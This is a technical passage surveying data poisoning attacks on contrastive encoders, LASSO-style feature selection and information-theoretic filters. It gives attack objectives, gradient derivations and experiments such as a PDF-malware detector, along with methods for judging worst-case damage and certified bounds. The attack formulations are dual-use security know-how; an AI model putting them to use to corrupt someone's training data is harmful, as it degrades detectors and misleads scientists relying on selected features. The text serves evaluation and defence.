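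Her objective therefore involves two rounds of training:

$$\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta) = L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}, h^\star, w^\star)$$

$$h^\star \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_h\ L(\mathcal{D}_{\text{task}}, h, w^\star), \qquad w^\star \in \operatorname*{arg\,min}_w\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}} \cup \mathcal{D}_c', w)$$

The encoder's parameters $w^\star$ minimise the contrastive loss on the poisoned images. The classifier $h^\star$ then learns the later task from the encoder's representations, and the attacker measures the classifier's loss on validation data for that task. If she doesn't know the task, her $\theta$ has to include a guess. An encoder can be poor for one task and adequate for another, so an evaluator should try several tasks and name them alongside the results.

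*Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) tested earlier attacks designed for supervised learning on three common contrastive methods, SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, and found them mostly ineffective. Those attacks make faint changes to the training images, and the changes are similar within each class. A network trained with labels can learn to recognise cats by their shared change instead of by the animals themselves, and it then fails on unaltered photographs. Contrastive training uses no labels, so it doesn't reward the network for linking the change to a class. Zhou and colleagues' triggers also differed by class and did affect contrastive networks, but only as a backdoor.

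The paper then proposes Contrastive Poisoning, an attack designed for contrastive learning, and presents it as the first indiscriminate attack to work against such training. It also concludes that contrastive learning resists indiscriminate poisoning better than supervised learning does. Results from the older attacks alone would have led to the same conclusion, but they would have been poor evidence for it because those attacks were designed against a different learner. A fair comparison requires testing each kind of training against an attack optimised against it.

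The "attacker" in this work may be someone protecting her own photographs from unauthorised use. She can alter every picture she publishes, and if a model learns from her pictures alone, the poisoning fraction is 100%. Results from this setting are weak evidence of what an outsider could do by contributing a few images to a large collection.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) calculates its "poisoning fraction" relative to the clean data alone, so readers have to convert its percentages before comparing them with those in other papers.

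### How close each attack comes to the maximum

The attacker can calculate an exact maximum when the learner's response to a new point has a simple formula, as it does for a mean. For other learners, an attack may fail only because the search was weak.

| Learner | What the objective measures | What limits $\Phi$ | How the attacker finds the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid detector, average-out | displacement of the centre towards a target | the detector must accept each point; share of traffic | exactly, by proof |
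| Centroid detector, nearest-out | the same | the same acceptance rule | exactly for each step, heuristically for the series |
| PCA detector, first two attackers | no explicit objective; the rules aim to raise variance | traffic can only be added, on the target route | hand-made rules |
| PCA detector, third attacker | size of the flood that goes undetected, replaced by the swings in traffic on the target route | a budget for added traffic, on any link | approximately, on a simplified problem |
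| LDA | closeness of the learned topics to the target topics | small changes to the documents | approximately, up to local optima |
| Contrastive encoder | loss on a later task | changes to the images the attacker supplies | approximately, with a guess at the task |

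## Applying the problem to feature selection

A spam filter that uses feature selection may start with a large dictionary and keep only the words that best separate spam from legitimate mail. The smaller model trains faster, often generalises better and is easier to interpret. An attacker who poisons the training data can change which features the learner keeps, and so affect every classifier built on those features.

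### How embedded methods select features

*Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (Liu and Ditzler, 2021) describes three groups of feature selection methods. *Filters* score features with a statistic that needs no classifier. *Wrappers* train a classifier on different subsets of features and keep the best subset. *Embedded methods* select features while they train the model, so an attacker can treat the selection as ordinary training.

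LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net are embedded methods. All three fit a linear function $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

and differ only in the penalty $\Omega$. Suppose that two uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, would get weights of 0.5 and 0.08 without a penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the three methods give them these weights:

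| Method | Penalty $\Omega(w)$ | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | sum of the absolute weights | 0.400 | 0 |
| Ridge | half the sum of the squared weights | 0.455 | 0.073 |
| Elastic net, $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho$ times the LASSO penalty plus $1 - \rho$ times the ridge penalty | 0.429 | 0.029 |

LASSO takes 0.1 off each weight and stops at zero, so the weak feature drops out. Ridge shrinks both weights by the same factor and never removes a feature by itself. With any of the three methods, a user who wants exactly $k$ features can keep the $k$ with the largest absolute weights.

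### Two goals and a new $\theta$

Xiao and colleagues distinguish two goals for an attacker who poisons feature selection. The availability goal is to make the learner choose features on which a classifier makes as many errors as possible. The integrity goal is to change the selection slightly so that the finished classifier is easier to evade. A spammer, for instance, might want the filter to drop the words she uses most, or to rely on features she can easily change.

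To test for steering, an evaluator needs a measure of how easy the selected features are to manipulate. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) provides one for defenders. It chooses the subset that maximises $G + \lambda S$, where $G$ is the classifier's performance on new data without an attack, $S$ is its security against evasion, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to security. $S$ is measured by an average distance that samples must move to change the classifier's decision. An attacker trying to steer the selection could use $-S$ as her objective. The distance may depend on how many features the learner keeps, so comparisons are safest between subsets of the same size.

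The attacker's knowledge also changes. Xiao and colleagues write it as

$$\theta_{\text{PK}} = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, h, \mathcal{L}), \qquad \theta_{\text{LK}} = (\hat{\mathcal{D}}, \mathcal{X}, h, \mathcal{L})$$

for perfect and limited knowledge. The selection algorithm $h$ takes a dataset and returns a subset of the features, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the criterion it minimises. For a wrapper, the criterion could be the error of a particular classifier. For LASSO, it is the penalised loss above. The attacker with limited knowledge lacks only the training data, for which she uses a surrogate $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$.

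### The attack on LASSO, ridge and the elastic net

Xiao and colleagues work out the attack that ruins the selection. For one attack point $x_c$ with a fixed label $y_c$, the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f(\hat{x}_j) - \hat{y}_j\right)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

where the sum covers the $m$ samples of her surrogate data, and $f$ is the model trained on those samples together with $x_c$. With perfect knowledge, she uses the real data instead. The score is the learner's own criterion, calculated without the attack point. The clean model minimises this criterion, so no attack point can push the score below its value for the clean model. The score includes the penalty, however, so a point can raise it by enlarging the weights without causing more errors.

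When Liu and Ditzler restate this objective, they include the attack point in the sum, which biases the score.

The gradient again comes from the conditions that hold at the end of training:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)x_i + \lambda r = 0, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right) = 0$$

These sums include the attack point, and $r$ is the derivative of the penalty. For ridge, $r = w$. For LASSO, the entry $r_k$ is 1 if the weight $w_k$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. At zero, the absolute value has a corner, and $r_k$ can be anything from −1 to 1. Trying all the possible values would take far too long. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by solving the first condition for $r$:

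$$r = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) - y_i\right)x_i$$

For the LASSO weights in the table above, this gives $r = 1$ for the first feature and $r = 0.8$ for the second. The second feature's correlation with the label is therefore 80% of what it would need to be for the feature to be selected.

Implicit differentiation of the two conditions gives a linear system for how $w$ and $b$ change as $x_c$ moves:

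$$\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma + \lambda v & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial w/\partial x_c \\ \partial b/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -\frac{1}{n}\begin{bmatrix} M \\ w^\top \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M = x_c w^\top + \left(f(x_c) - y_c\right)I$$

$\Sigma$ is the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ over the training data, $\mu$ is the mean of the samples and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $v$ describes how $r$ changes with $w$. It is $I$ for ridge, $(1 - \rho)I$ for the elastic net and zero for LASSO. The chain rule then turns the solution into the gradient of her score:

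$$\nabla\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(f(\hat{x}_j) - \hat{y}_j\right)\left(\hat{x}_j^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial b}{\partial x_c}\right) + \lambda r^\top\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}$$

She moves $x_c$ along this gradient and *projects* the result onto the box, which means setting any feature that has left its allowed range to the nearest limit. A feature at 0.9 with a gradient of 0.5 in a box from 0 to 1 therefore moves only to 1. If $d$ is the move after projection, a line search tries the full step and then ever smaller fractions $\eta$ of it, until the score has risen enough:

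$$\mathcal{A}(x_c + \eta d) \ge \mathcal{A}(x_c) + \sigma\eta\lVert d\rVert^2$$

where $\sigma$ is a small positive constant. The paper's algorithm prints this condition with "≤" and a minus sign, which is the rule for minimising a function. Anyone who copied it literally would accept steps that weaken the attack.

If the features are whole numbers, such as word counts, the attacker uses the gradient only as a guide. The attacker tries changing one feature at a time, starting with those with the largest gradients, and keeps the change that raises the score most.

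### A derivative that assumes a fixed selection

The derivative for LASSO is valid only while the set of selected features stays the same, yet the attacker wants to change that set. A small example shows what can go wrong. The clean data has one feature and four samples, $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, so the feature provides no information about the label. The model is $y = wx$, and training minimises half the sum of the squared errors plus $|w|$. The attacker adds the point $(x_c, 1)$, which gives

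$$w = 0 \ \text{ for } 0 \le x_c \le 1, \qquad w = \frac{x_c - 1}{4 + x_c^2} \ \text{ for } x_c > 1$$

LASSO selects the useless feature only once $x_c$ exceeds 1.

| $x_c$ | Trained $w$ | True rate of change of $w$ | Rate from the linear system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 to the left, 0.2 to the right | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

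The system is correct only for selected features. Setting $v$ to zero assumes that $r$ stays fixed, but the $r$ of a discarded feature changes while its weight stays at zero. A system that covers only the selected features gives the exact derivative.

Correcting the system doesn't help the attacker, though. At $x_c = 0.5$, the exact gradient of her score is zero, so the search never moves, even though moving to 3 would make LASSO select the feature. The uncorrected system gives a gradient of 0.12, which points towards 3. With the fixed step size in Frederickson and colleagues' version of the attack, the point would eventually pass 1. The line search would reject the same steps, because the score stays flat until the point passes 1. This is another reason to start the search from several places, including the edges of the box.

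At $x_c = 1$, the feature is at the threshold for selection, and the derivative depends on whether one counts it as selected. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (2021) describes the same ambiguity for the derivative with respect to $\lambda$. *Implicit differentiation for fast hyperparameter selection in non-smooth convex learning* (2021) proves that, under some technical conditions, the solutions of such problems are differentiable once the training algorithm has identified the selected set. Neither result identifies which feature outside the selected set an attacker could bring in.

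### The experiment on PDF malware

Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. Each feature is the number of times a keyword appears in the file's structure. They collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 benign files and took 114 keywords from the 1,000 earliest files. They drew five training sets of 300 files and five test sets of 5,000 from the rest. They drew another five sets of 300 for the attacker with limited knowledge to use as surrogates.

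The attacker added up to 75 samples, a poisoning fraction of 20%. At that fraction, LASSO's error rate rose from about 2% to 20%, and those of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Adding copies of randomly chosen training samples with flipped labels raised the error rates much less. Attacks made with surrogate data worked about as well as those made with the real data, so hiding the training files would hardly have protected this detector. These error rates may overstate the danger to a learner that re-tunes $\lambda$ on trusted data, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later argued.

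The detector caps each keyword count at 20 and divides it by 20, so every feature lies between 0 and 1. A file that repeats a keyword 2,000 times gets the value 1, the same as a file that repeats it 20 times. Without the cap, the first file would get the value 100. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker could then influence training as much as she liked. They chose the cap because it limits the attacker without making the detector less accurate on clean data.

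The cap therefore shrinks $\Phi$, and no attacker can avoid this because the cap is part of the detector. The 20% error rate applies to a system that already has this protection. A detector with uncapped counts could do far worse. An evaluator could repeat the test with several caps to measure how much each one helps.

### Measuring the change in the selection

To measure how much the selected features changed, Xiao and colleagues used an index that Ludmila Kuncheva proposed in 2007. For two subsets of $k$ features out of $d$, with $r$ features in common, it is

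$$I_C = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d - k)}$$

Here $r$ is the number of features the two subsets share, not the derivative of the penalty. Two random subsets of $k$ features, drawn from $d$, share $k^2/d$ on average, and the index is zero when $r$ equals this average. With 114 features and subsets of 30, the average is $900/114 \approx 7.9$.

| Features in common, out of 30 | 30 | 19 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
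| Kuncheva's index | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.005 | −0.36 |

Chance would produce eight shared features out of 30, so this overlap is not evidence of remaining agreement. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) reports that Kuncheva considered stability values above 0.5 to be high, which here requires at least 19 shared features.

Xiao and colleagues ranked the features by absolute weight and compared the top 30 and the top 50 with and without poisoning. The index fell quickly towards zero, especially for LASSO and the elastic net. LASSO's selection was almost random with less than 5% of the training data poisoned (at most 15 attack samples).

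They conclude that the attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, but an index near zero shows only that the poisoned and clean selections overlap no more than they would by chance. It doesn't show that she could have made the learner choose particular features, and her objective in this experiment was to cause errors.

Kuncheva's index has two further weaknesses in this setting. If LASSO gives fewer than 30 features a non-zero weight, the rest of its top 30 depends on how the software breaks ties. The index also requires subsets of equal size, but the number of features LASSO selects can vary. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) discusses later proposals that stability measures should remain valid for subsets of any size, correct for chance and have fixed upper and lower bounds. Many widely used measures lack at least one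 of these properties.

### Why sparse selection suffers more

These results look surprising because LASSO has a reputation for robustness, which comes from discarding weak features. Xiao and colleagues explain that this robustness applies to random changes in the data. Keeping fewer features reduces the variance of LASSO's errors but adds some bias. Attack samples add to that bias because they all push in the same direction, whereas random disturbances mostly cancel out.

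For example, suppose LASSO selects a feature once the sum, over all samples, of the feature's value times the label exceeds 50. Adding 75 random samples that each contribute 1 or −1 typically shifts this sum by about $\sqrt{75} \approx 9$, whereas adding 75 attack samples that each contribute 1 shifts it by 75.

Ridge resisted the attack better. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because ridge spreads its weights over more features, so each training sample has less influence on the ranking, but they did not test this explanation separately.

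Sparse models may still be the better choice against other attacks. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) reports that embedded selection made linear models more robust to attacks on the finished model, but Xiao and colleagues cite a study that found the opposite for evasion. An evaluator therefore has to test poisoning and evasion separately before recommending a sparse model.

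### What the attacker gains from seeing the data

In the PDF experiment, an attacker with surrogate data did about as well as one with the real data. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, prove that this cannot hold in general. They define two games that differ only in the order of events:

| | Data-oblivious attacker | Data-aware attacker |
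|---|---|---|
| First | she chooses $k$ attack samples | the learner draws its training data |
| Then | the learner draws its training data | she sees the data and chooses $k$ attack samples |
| She wins if | LASSO's selected set changes | LASSO's selected set changes |

Both attackers know the algorithm and the distribution the data comes from. The theorem shows that for any number of attack samples $k$ and any two probabilities $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$ between 0 and 1, such as 1% and 99%, there is a regression problem on which LASSO selects the right features with high probability when there is no attack. On this problem, no data-oblivious attacker wins with probability above $\varepsilon_1$, but some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least $\varepsilon_2$.

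The proof uses *unstable features*, which LASSO leaves out but would select if $k$ suitable samples were added. Suppose again that LASSO selects a feature when a sum exceeds 50, this time the sum of the feature's values multiplied by the model's errors. Four irrelevant features have sums of 12, −5, 43 and 20 in the data the learner happened to draw. Ten attack samples can raise one sum by 10 if each has the value 1 for that feature, 0 for the others and a label of 1.

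An attacker who sees the data picks the third feature and raises its sum to 53. An attacker who knows only the distribution has no reason to prefer any feature, because a new draw could make a different one unstable. She therefore succeeds one time in four. With 1,000 irrelevant features, one of them unstable, she would succeed one time in 1,000. Having many features also makes it likely that at least one is unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore build their problem with many features, each rarely unstable.

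The result depends on the modification space. In the games, the absolute values in each attack sample may sum to at most 1, so an attacker who splits this equally among all four features can raise each sum by only 2.5, and the third sum reaches 45.5. Some later definitions in the paper limit only the largest value in each sample. Under that limit, she could give all four features the value 1 in all ten samples, which would raise the third sum to 53 without her having seen the data. The box in the PDF experiment is a limit of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply there.

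The theorem and the PDF experiment also use different measures of success. In the games, the attacker wins if a single irrelevant feature enters the set, even if predictions barely change. Xiao and colleagues instead measured errors and the overlap of whole subsets. Their detector also had only 114 features for 300 samples.

Deng and colleagues tested data with many more features, including an artificial dataset with 300 samples and 500,000 features. The attacker saw between 0% and 100% of the samples, picked the feature that looked most unstable and added points until LASSO selected it. She needed many more points on average when she saw none of the data than when she saw all of it. On two sets of gene measurements (187 patients and 19,993 genes; 171 patients and 5,748 genes), even half the data was not enough to find the most unstable feature. On images of digits, which are less noisy,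 a smaller share of the data was enough to help her.

Keeping training data secret can therefore be an effective defence when the data is noisy and has many features, if the attacker's samples can't push many features at once. A test that assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge would overstate what an outsider could do to such a system.

### Steering LASSO towards chosen features

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, study an attacker who has particular features in mind. She sees the whole dataset and alters existing values instead of adding samples. With $w^0$ for the weights before the attack, and in the notation used here, her objective is

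$$\mathcal{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in E} e_i w_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S} s_i w_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in U} \mu_i\left(w_i - w_i^0\right)^2$$

$E$ contains the features the attacker wants to promote, $S$ those she wants to suppress and $U$ those she wants to leave alone. The positive numbers $e_i$, $s_i$ and $\mu_i$ set how much she cares about each feature. The last sum makes the attack harder to notice. Her modification space limits the total change to the labels and to the features, each measured by a chosen distance.

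LASSO's penalty is not differentiable where a weight is zero, so Li and colleagues replace each $|w_i|$ with a new variable $u_i$ and require $-u_i \le w_i \le u_i$. They replace this requirement with a smooth penalty, $-\tfrac{1}{t}\log(u_i^2 - w_i^2)$, which grows without limit as $w_i$ approaches either bound. As $t$ grows, the solution approaches that of ordinary LASSO.

In the example with four samples, LASSO gives the useless feature a weight of exactly zero at $x_c = 0.5$. The smoothed version gives it a weight of 0.056 with $t = 10$ and 0.011 with $t = 100$, and the weight rises as $x_c$ increases. The search can therefore follow the gradient before LASSO selects the feature. Because this gradient comes from a slightly different learner, the evaluator still has to retrain ordinary LASSO on the altered data to confirm the result.

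Li and colleagues tried to promote one weight and suppress another on artificial data with 30 samples and 50 features. Under the same limit on the sum of the absolute changes, the attack scored −0.01 when it altered only the labels, 0.10 when it altered only the features, and 0.23 when it altered both. The attacker who altered both had a separate budget for each, and so had the most room to make changes.

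They also attacked three practical uses of LASSO and its variants. *Group LASSO* selects or drops whole groups of features, and *sparse group LASSO* can also drop single features within a group.

| Task | Method | What the attack achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the octane rating of petrol from 401 wavelengths | LASSO | suppressed two important wavelengths and promoted two that had zero weight; $r^2$ fell from 0.979 to 0.694 |
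| Finding the directions of four signal sources with 30 sensors | group LASSO | hid one source and created a false one |
| Predicting temperatures in Brazil from ocean records | sparse group LASSO | replaced an ocean location near Brazil with another; $r^2$ fell from 0.55 to 0.37 |

Here $r^2$ is the share of the variation in new data that the model explains. The octane result comes from only 60 samples, 12 of them for testing, and is not compared with the effect of random changes of the same size. The experiments nevertheless support the claim that an attacker can steer LASSO towards features she has chosen, which the index in the PDF experiment could not support. The attack relies on a great deal of power, since she knows every value and may alter any of them. An outsider who can only add samples would find it harder.

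In the climate example, the attack lowers $r^2$ and also changes which locations are selected. A scientist who used those locations to explain temperatures in Brazil would draw the wrong conclusion, even if the predictions remained acceptable. If people will interpret the selected features, an evaluator should report both the error and which features changed.

### Filters and recent tests

Liu and Ditzler apply the same argmax to filters based on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One such filter, mRMR, first picks the feature with the most information about the label. It then scores each remaining feature by its mutual information with the label minus its average mutual information with the features already selected.

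An almost harmless attack can produce a low value of Kuncheva's index. Suppose that features A, B and C have 0.50, 0.49 and 0.20 bits of information about the label, and that A and B overlap by 0.45 bits while C overlaps with neither. The filter picks A and then C, because B's overlap with A reduces its score to 0.04. If poisoning raises B's information to 0.51 bits, the filter picks B and C instead. The new pair is nearly as useful, but Kuncheva's index for the two pairs is −0.5, which is worse than chance.

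Liu and Ditzler tested their attack on 16 datasets and found that poisoned data made for one filter also affected others among the seven they examined. Gupta, Golota and Ditzler tested a gradient-based attack against three filters on five datasets and found that it made the filters' selections much less stable. Not using a classifier is therefore not enough to protect a filter from poisoning.

Recent defences have been tested against weaker attacks. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, flipped 5% or 15% of the training labels in a malware dataset with more than 260 features. They compared five classifiers with and without four feature-reduction methods. Under label flipping, reduction made little difference for decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, but all four methods reduced the loss of accuracy for support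 vector machines (SVMs). However, the attack flipped labels near an SVM's decision boundary without accounting for how the learner reduced its features.

Their "mitigation score" also needs careful interpretation. It is the accuracy lost to the attack without reduction minus the accuracy lost with reduction. If an attack lowers accuracy from 90% to 80% without reduction and from 70% to 65% with it, the score favours reduction by 5 percentage points, although the reduced model is less accurate both with and without the attack.

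*Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) tests feature selection more directly by checking whether the learner recovers exactly the six relevant features out of 256. The data is spread over 12 machines, and the attacker controls one or two of them. The attacks follow fixed rules, such as sending random values, rather than being optimised to do the most damage. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) uses a worst-case search, but over small changes to the inputs during training. It removes features whose contribution is unstable under such changes, which addresses evasion more than poisoning.

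## Judging whether the result shows the worst case

A poisoning test produces a set of attack samples and a measurement of the damage they did, such as a rise in error rate from 2% to 20%. Whether 20% is the worst case depends on how good the search for damaging samples was, which the figure alone doesn't show.

### Lower and upper bounds

The samples that a search finds belong to $\Phi$, so the damage they do in a test is a lower bound on the worst damage possible within $\Phi$. This is true even if the attacker knows everything about the system, because the search can still get stuck at a local maximum, as in the regression example with one attack point.

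Biggio and Roli write that perfect-knowledge attacks provide "empirical upper bounds" on the loss of performance, by which they mean bounds on what attackers with less knowledge can do. Knowing more can't lower an attacker's best possible score, so the true maximum under perfect knowledge is an upper bound for any less informed attacker with the same $\Phi$ and objective. A measured figure is such a bound only if the search reached that maximum. In some transfer experiments, samples made on a surrogate did more damage than those made with perfect knowledge, so the search clearly had not reached it.

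An evaluator should therefore report "at least 20%". Claiming "at most" requires a proof that covers every set in $\Phi$, which gives a *certified upper bound*:

$$\text{damage found} \ \le\ \text{worst damage within } \Phi \ \le\ \text{certified bound}$$

If the two outer values are close, the evaluator knows the worst case almost exactly. If they are far apart, the cause may be a weak search, a loose proof, or both.

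### Checks that can expose a weak search

Random label flips are the baseline that takes the least compute. If $\Phi$ allows them and they do more damage than the optimised samples, either the search failed or its objective doesn't match the damage the evaluator measures. Doing more damage than random flips is only weak evidence that the search found the worst case. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) compared their own attack on an SVM with label flips and with the usual gradient search, both of which did much less damage. They thought label flipping was too weak and the gradient search got stuck in local optima.

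Restarting the search from several random points helps if a large enough share of the possible starting points lead to the best attack. In the regression example with a box from −20 to 20, every starting point above 0 leads to it, so five random starts all miss it only 3% of the time. If just 1% of starting points led to the best attack, 50 random starts would all miss it about 60% of the time. So even if 50 searches all find the same attack, a stronger one may exist.

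A security evaluation curve on which the damage falls as $\Phi$ grows also shows that the search failed, as it did with the clustering heuristic, provided that each space contains the previous one. An attacker who must add exactly $m$ samples, rather than at most $m$, might do worse with a larger $m$. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that, with unlimited data, a larger $m$ doesn't reduce the damage if she can add samples that look like the clean data, because she can fill her quota with them and keep the ratio of clean to harmful samples the same. She may not be able to add such samples if a filter discards some of the clean data. A rising curve is only weak evidence of a good search, since poor attacks also tend to do more damage with more samples.

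A second attack algorithm is often more revealing. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran three attacks on the same image classifiers. The attacker added samples equal to 3% of the clean data, a poisoning fraction of 2.9%. The table gives the fall in test accuracy in percentage points:

| Classifier and data | TGDA | Gradient Matching | Gradient Cancelling |
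|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 2.8 | 3.3 | 23.0 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 1.1 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 4.4 | 5.5 | 13.2 |

TGDA was one of the most effective attacks on neural networks at the time, but an evaluator who relied on it would have missed more than half of the damage in every row. Gradient Cancelling also underestimated the worst case in later CIFAR-10 experiments, where it lowered accuracy by less than 1% and metagradients did far more damage.

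The large gap between the two CIFAR-10 results for Gradient Cancelling may come from different training procedures or different modification spaces. Two attacks are comparable only if they search the same modification space $\Phi$. In their main results on the digits, Lu and colleagues allow pixel values outside the range of the clean images. Keeping the values within that range cut the damage to logistic regression from about 23 points to 11.

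The last check is to retrain the real system with the poisoned samples the attack found, because many attacks work on an approximation of that system. Lu and colleagues retrain every model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data, with the same random seed for each attack, and report only the accuracy they measure afterwards. Without this step, the attacker's score isn't even a lower bound on the worst-case damage to the real system.

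An average success rate can hide the worst case when an attack targets a specific sample. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, criticise studies that average the success rate over randomly chosen test samples. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of random targets. An attacker who needs one particular sample misclassified will probably fail, but one who can choose the target may find a sample on which the attack almost always works. Xu and colleagues can sort samples into easy and hard targets using only the clean model. They recommend judging attacks on the hardest samples and defending the easiest.

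### A bound that covers every attack

Even if every attack tried so far has failed, a stronger one may exist. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculate a loss that no attack in a given $\Phi$ can exceed, under two assumptions. Their learner discards every sample outside a fixed *feasible set* $\mathcal{F}$ and trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows all of this and adds $\varepsilon n$ samples to the $n$ clean ones. Because $\varepsilon$ is relative to the clean data, $\varepsilon = 30\%$ means that 23% of the combined data is poisoned.

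The argument has four steps:

1. The average loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training data. This is the first assumption, and it is reasonable for a large dataset and a suitably regularised model.
2. Adding the losses on the attack samples can only increase the total, because no sample has a negative loss.
3. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so any other model $w$ has a total at least as high on the same data.
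4. Under that model $w$, the attack samples can contribute at most $\varepsilon n$ times the loss of the single worst sample in $\mathcal{F}$.

For every choice of $w$, the loss of the poisoned model on new data is therefore, approximately, at most

$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} \ell(w; x, y)$$

where the sum covers the clean samples. The second assumption is that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data, since the derivation keeps all of it.

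The calculation is easy in the regression example, which has two clean points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), and one attack point with label −1, so $n = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. At $w = 0$, half the squared error is 0.5 for the first clean point and 2 for the second, an average of 1.25. For the attack point it is 0.5 wherever the point lies. This gives $U(0) = 1.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, so no attack point in any box can push the loss on the clean points above 1.5. The best attack reaches 1.37, so no other attack could raise the loss by more than about another 0.13.

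The bound can also be loose. If the box is [0, 2], the lowest value of $U$ is 1.25, at $w = 1/3$, but the best attack reaches only 0.56. The trained model fits the attack point badly here, and step 2 counts that point's loss as if it were damage.

Steinhardt and colleagues search for a good $w$ for a real dataset by repeatedly finding the sample in $\mathcal{F}$ with the highest loss under the current model, then adjusting the model to reduce $U$. The lowest $U$ they reach is the upper bound. The samples they collect form an actual attack, which provides the lower bound. For convex losses, they prove that the gap between the attack's training loss and the upper bound shrinks as the dataset grows.

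They first tested a filter that knows the true centre of each class and discards samples too far from it. A misclassified sample has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.07 means an error rate of at most 7%.

| Dataset | Clean samples | Added, relative to clean data | Error without an attack | Highest error under attack | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
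| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 3% | 12% | 23% | far above the attack |

On the two image datasets, the worst case lies in a narrow range. On the film reviews, the attack nearly doubled the error rate with a tenth as much poison. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gives the attacker many ways to stay within the filter's limits. The gap between the upper bound and the attack's result is wide there, partly because the attack has to use whole-number word counts and the upper bound is calculated without that restriction.

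A certificate is valid only for the filter in its proof. The earlier certificates assumed a filter that used the true class centres, which no real defender knows. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could distort the filter itself. With 30% poisoned data added, the error rate reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish, far above the earlier certificates. With up to 5% added, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify a training loss of at most 0.12 on the digits.

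Paudice and colleagues add that the bound applies to the loss and may be quite loose for the error rate. The bound also requires clean data and a convex loss. In a neural network, an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum, a possibility that step 3 excludes. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for comparing defences at the design stage and don't offer it as a guarantee for a system in use.

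### Why some datasets resist poisoning

Suya and colleagues ran four strong attacks on linear classifiers and found that they did similar damage on any one dataset, but very different damage on different datasets. Either some datasets are hard to poison, or all four attacks share a weakness. To find out, they simplify the bound by using the clean model for $w$:

$$\text{worst error rate} \ \le\ \text{loss of the clean model} + \varepsilon\,\ell_M(\text{Size})$$

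Size is the range of scores that the clean model gives to the samples the attacker may add, and $\ell_M$ turns this range into a loss. For the hinge loss, $\ell_M = 1 + \text{Size}$. With a clean loss of 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 3\%$, a Size of 4 limits the error rate to 20%, while a Size of 30 gives a useless limit of 98%.

The clean loss is low when the classes are far apart relative to their spread. Suya and colleagues therefore compare two ratios. Sep is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, and SD is the standard deviation of the scores within the classes. Both ratios should be high for datasets that resist poisoning. The results are for SVMs, with added samples equal to 3% of the clean data:

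| Dataset | Error without an attack | Increase under the best attack | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
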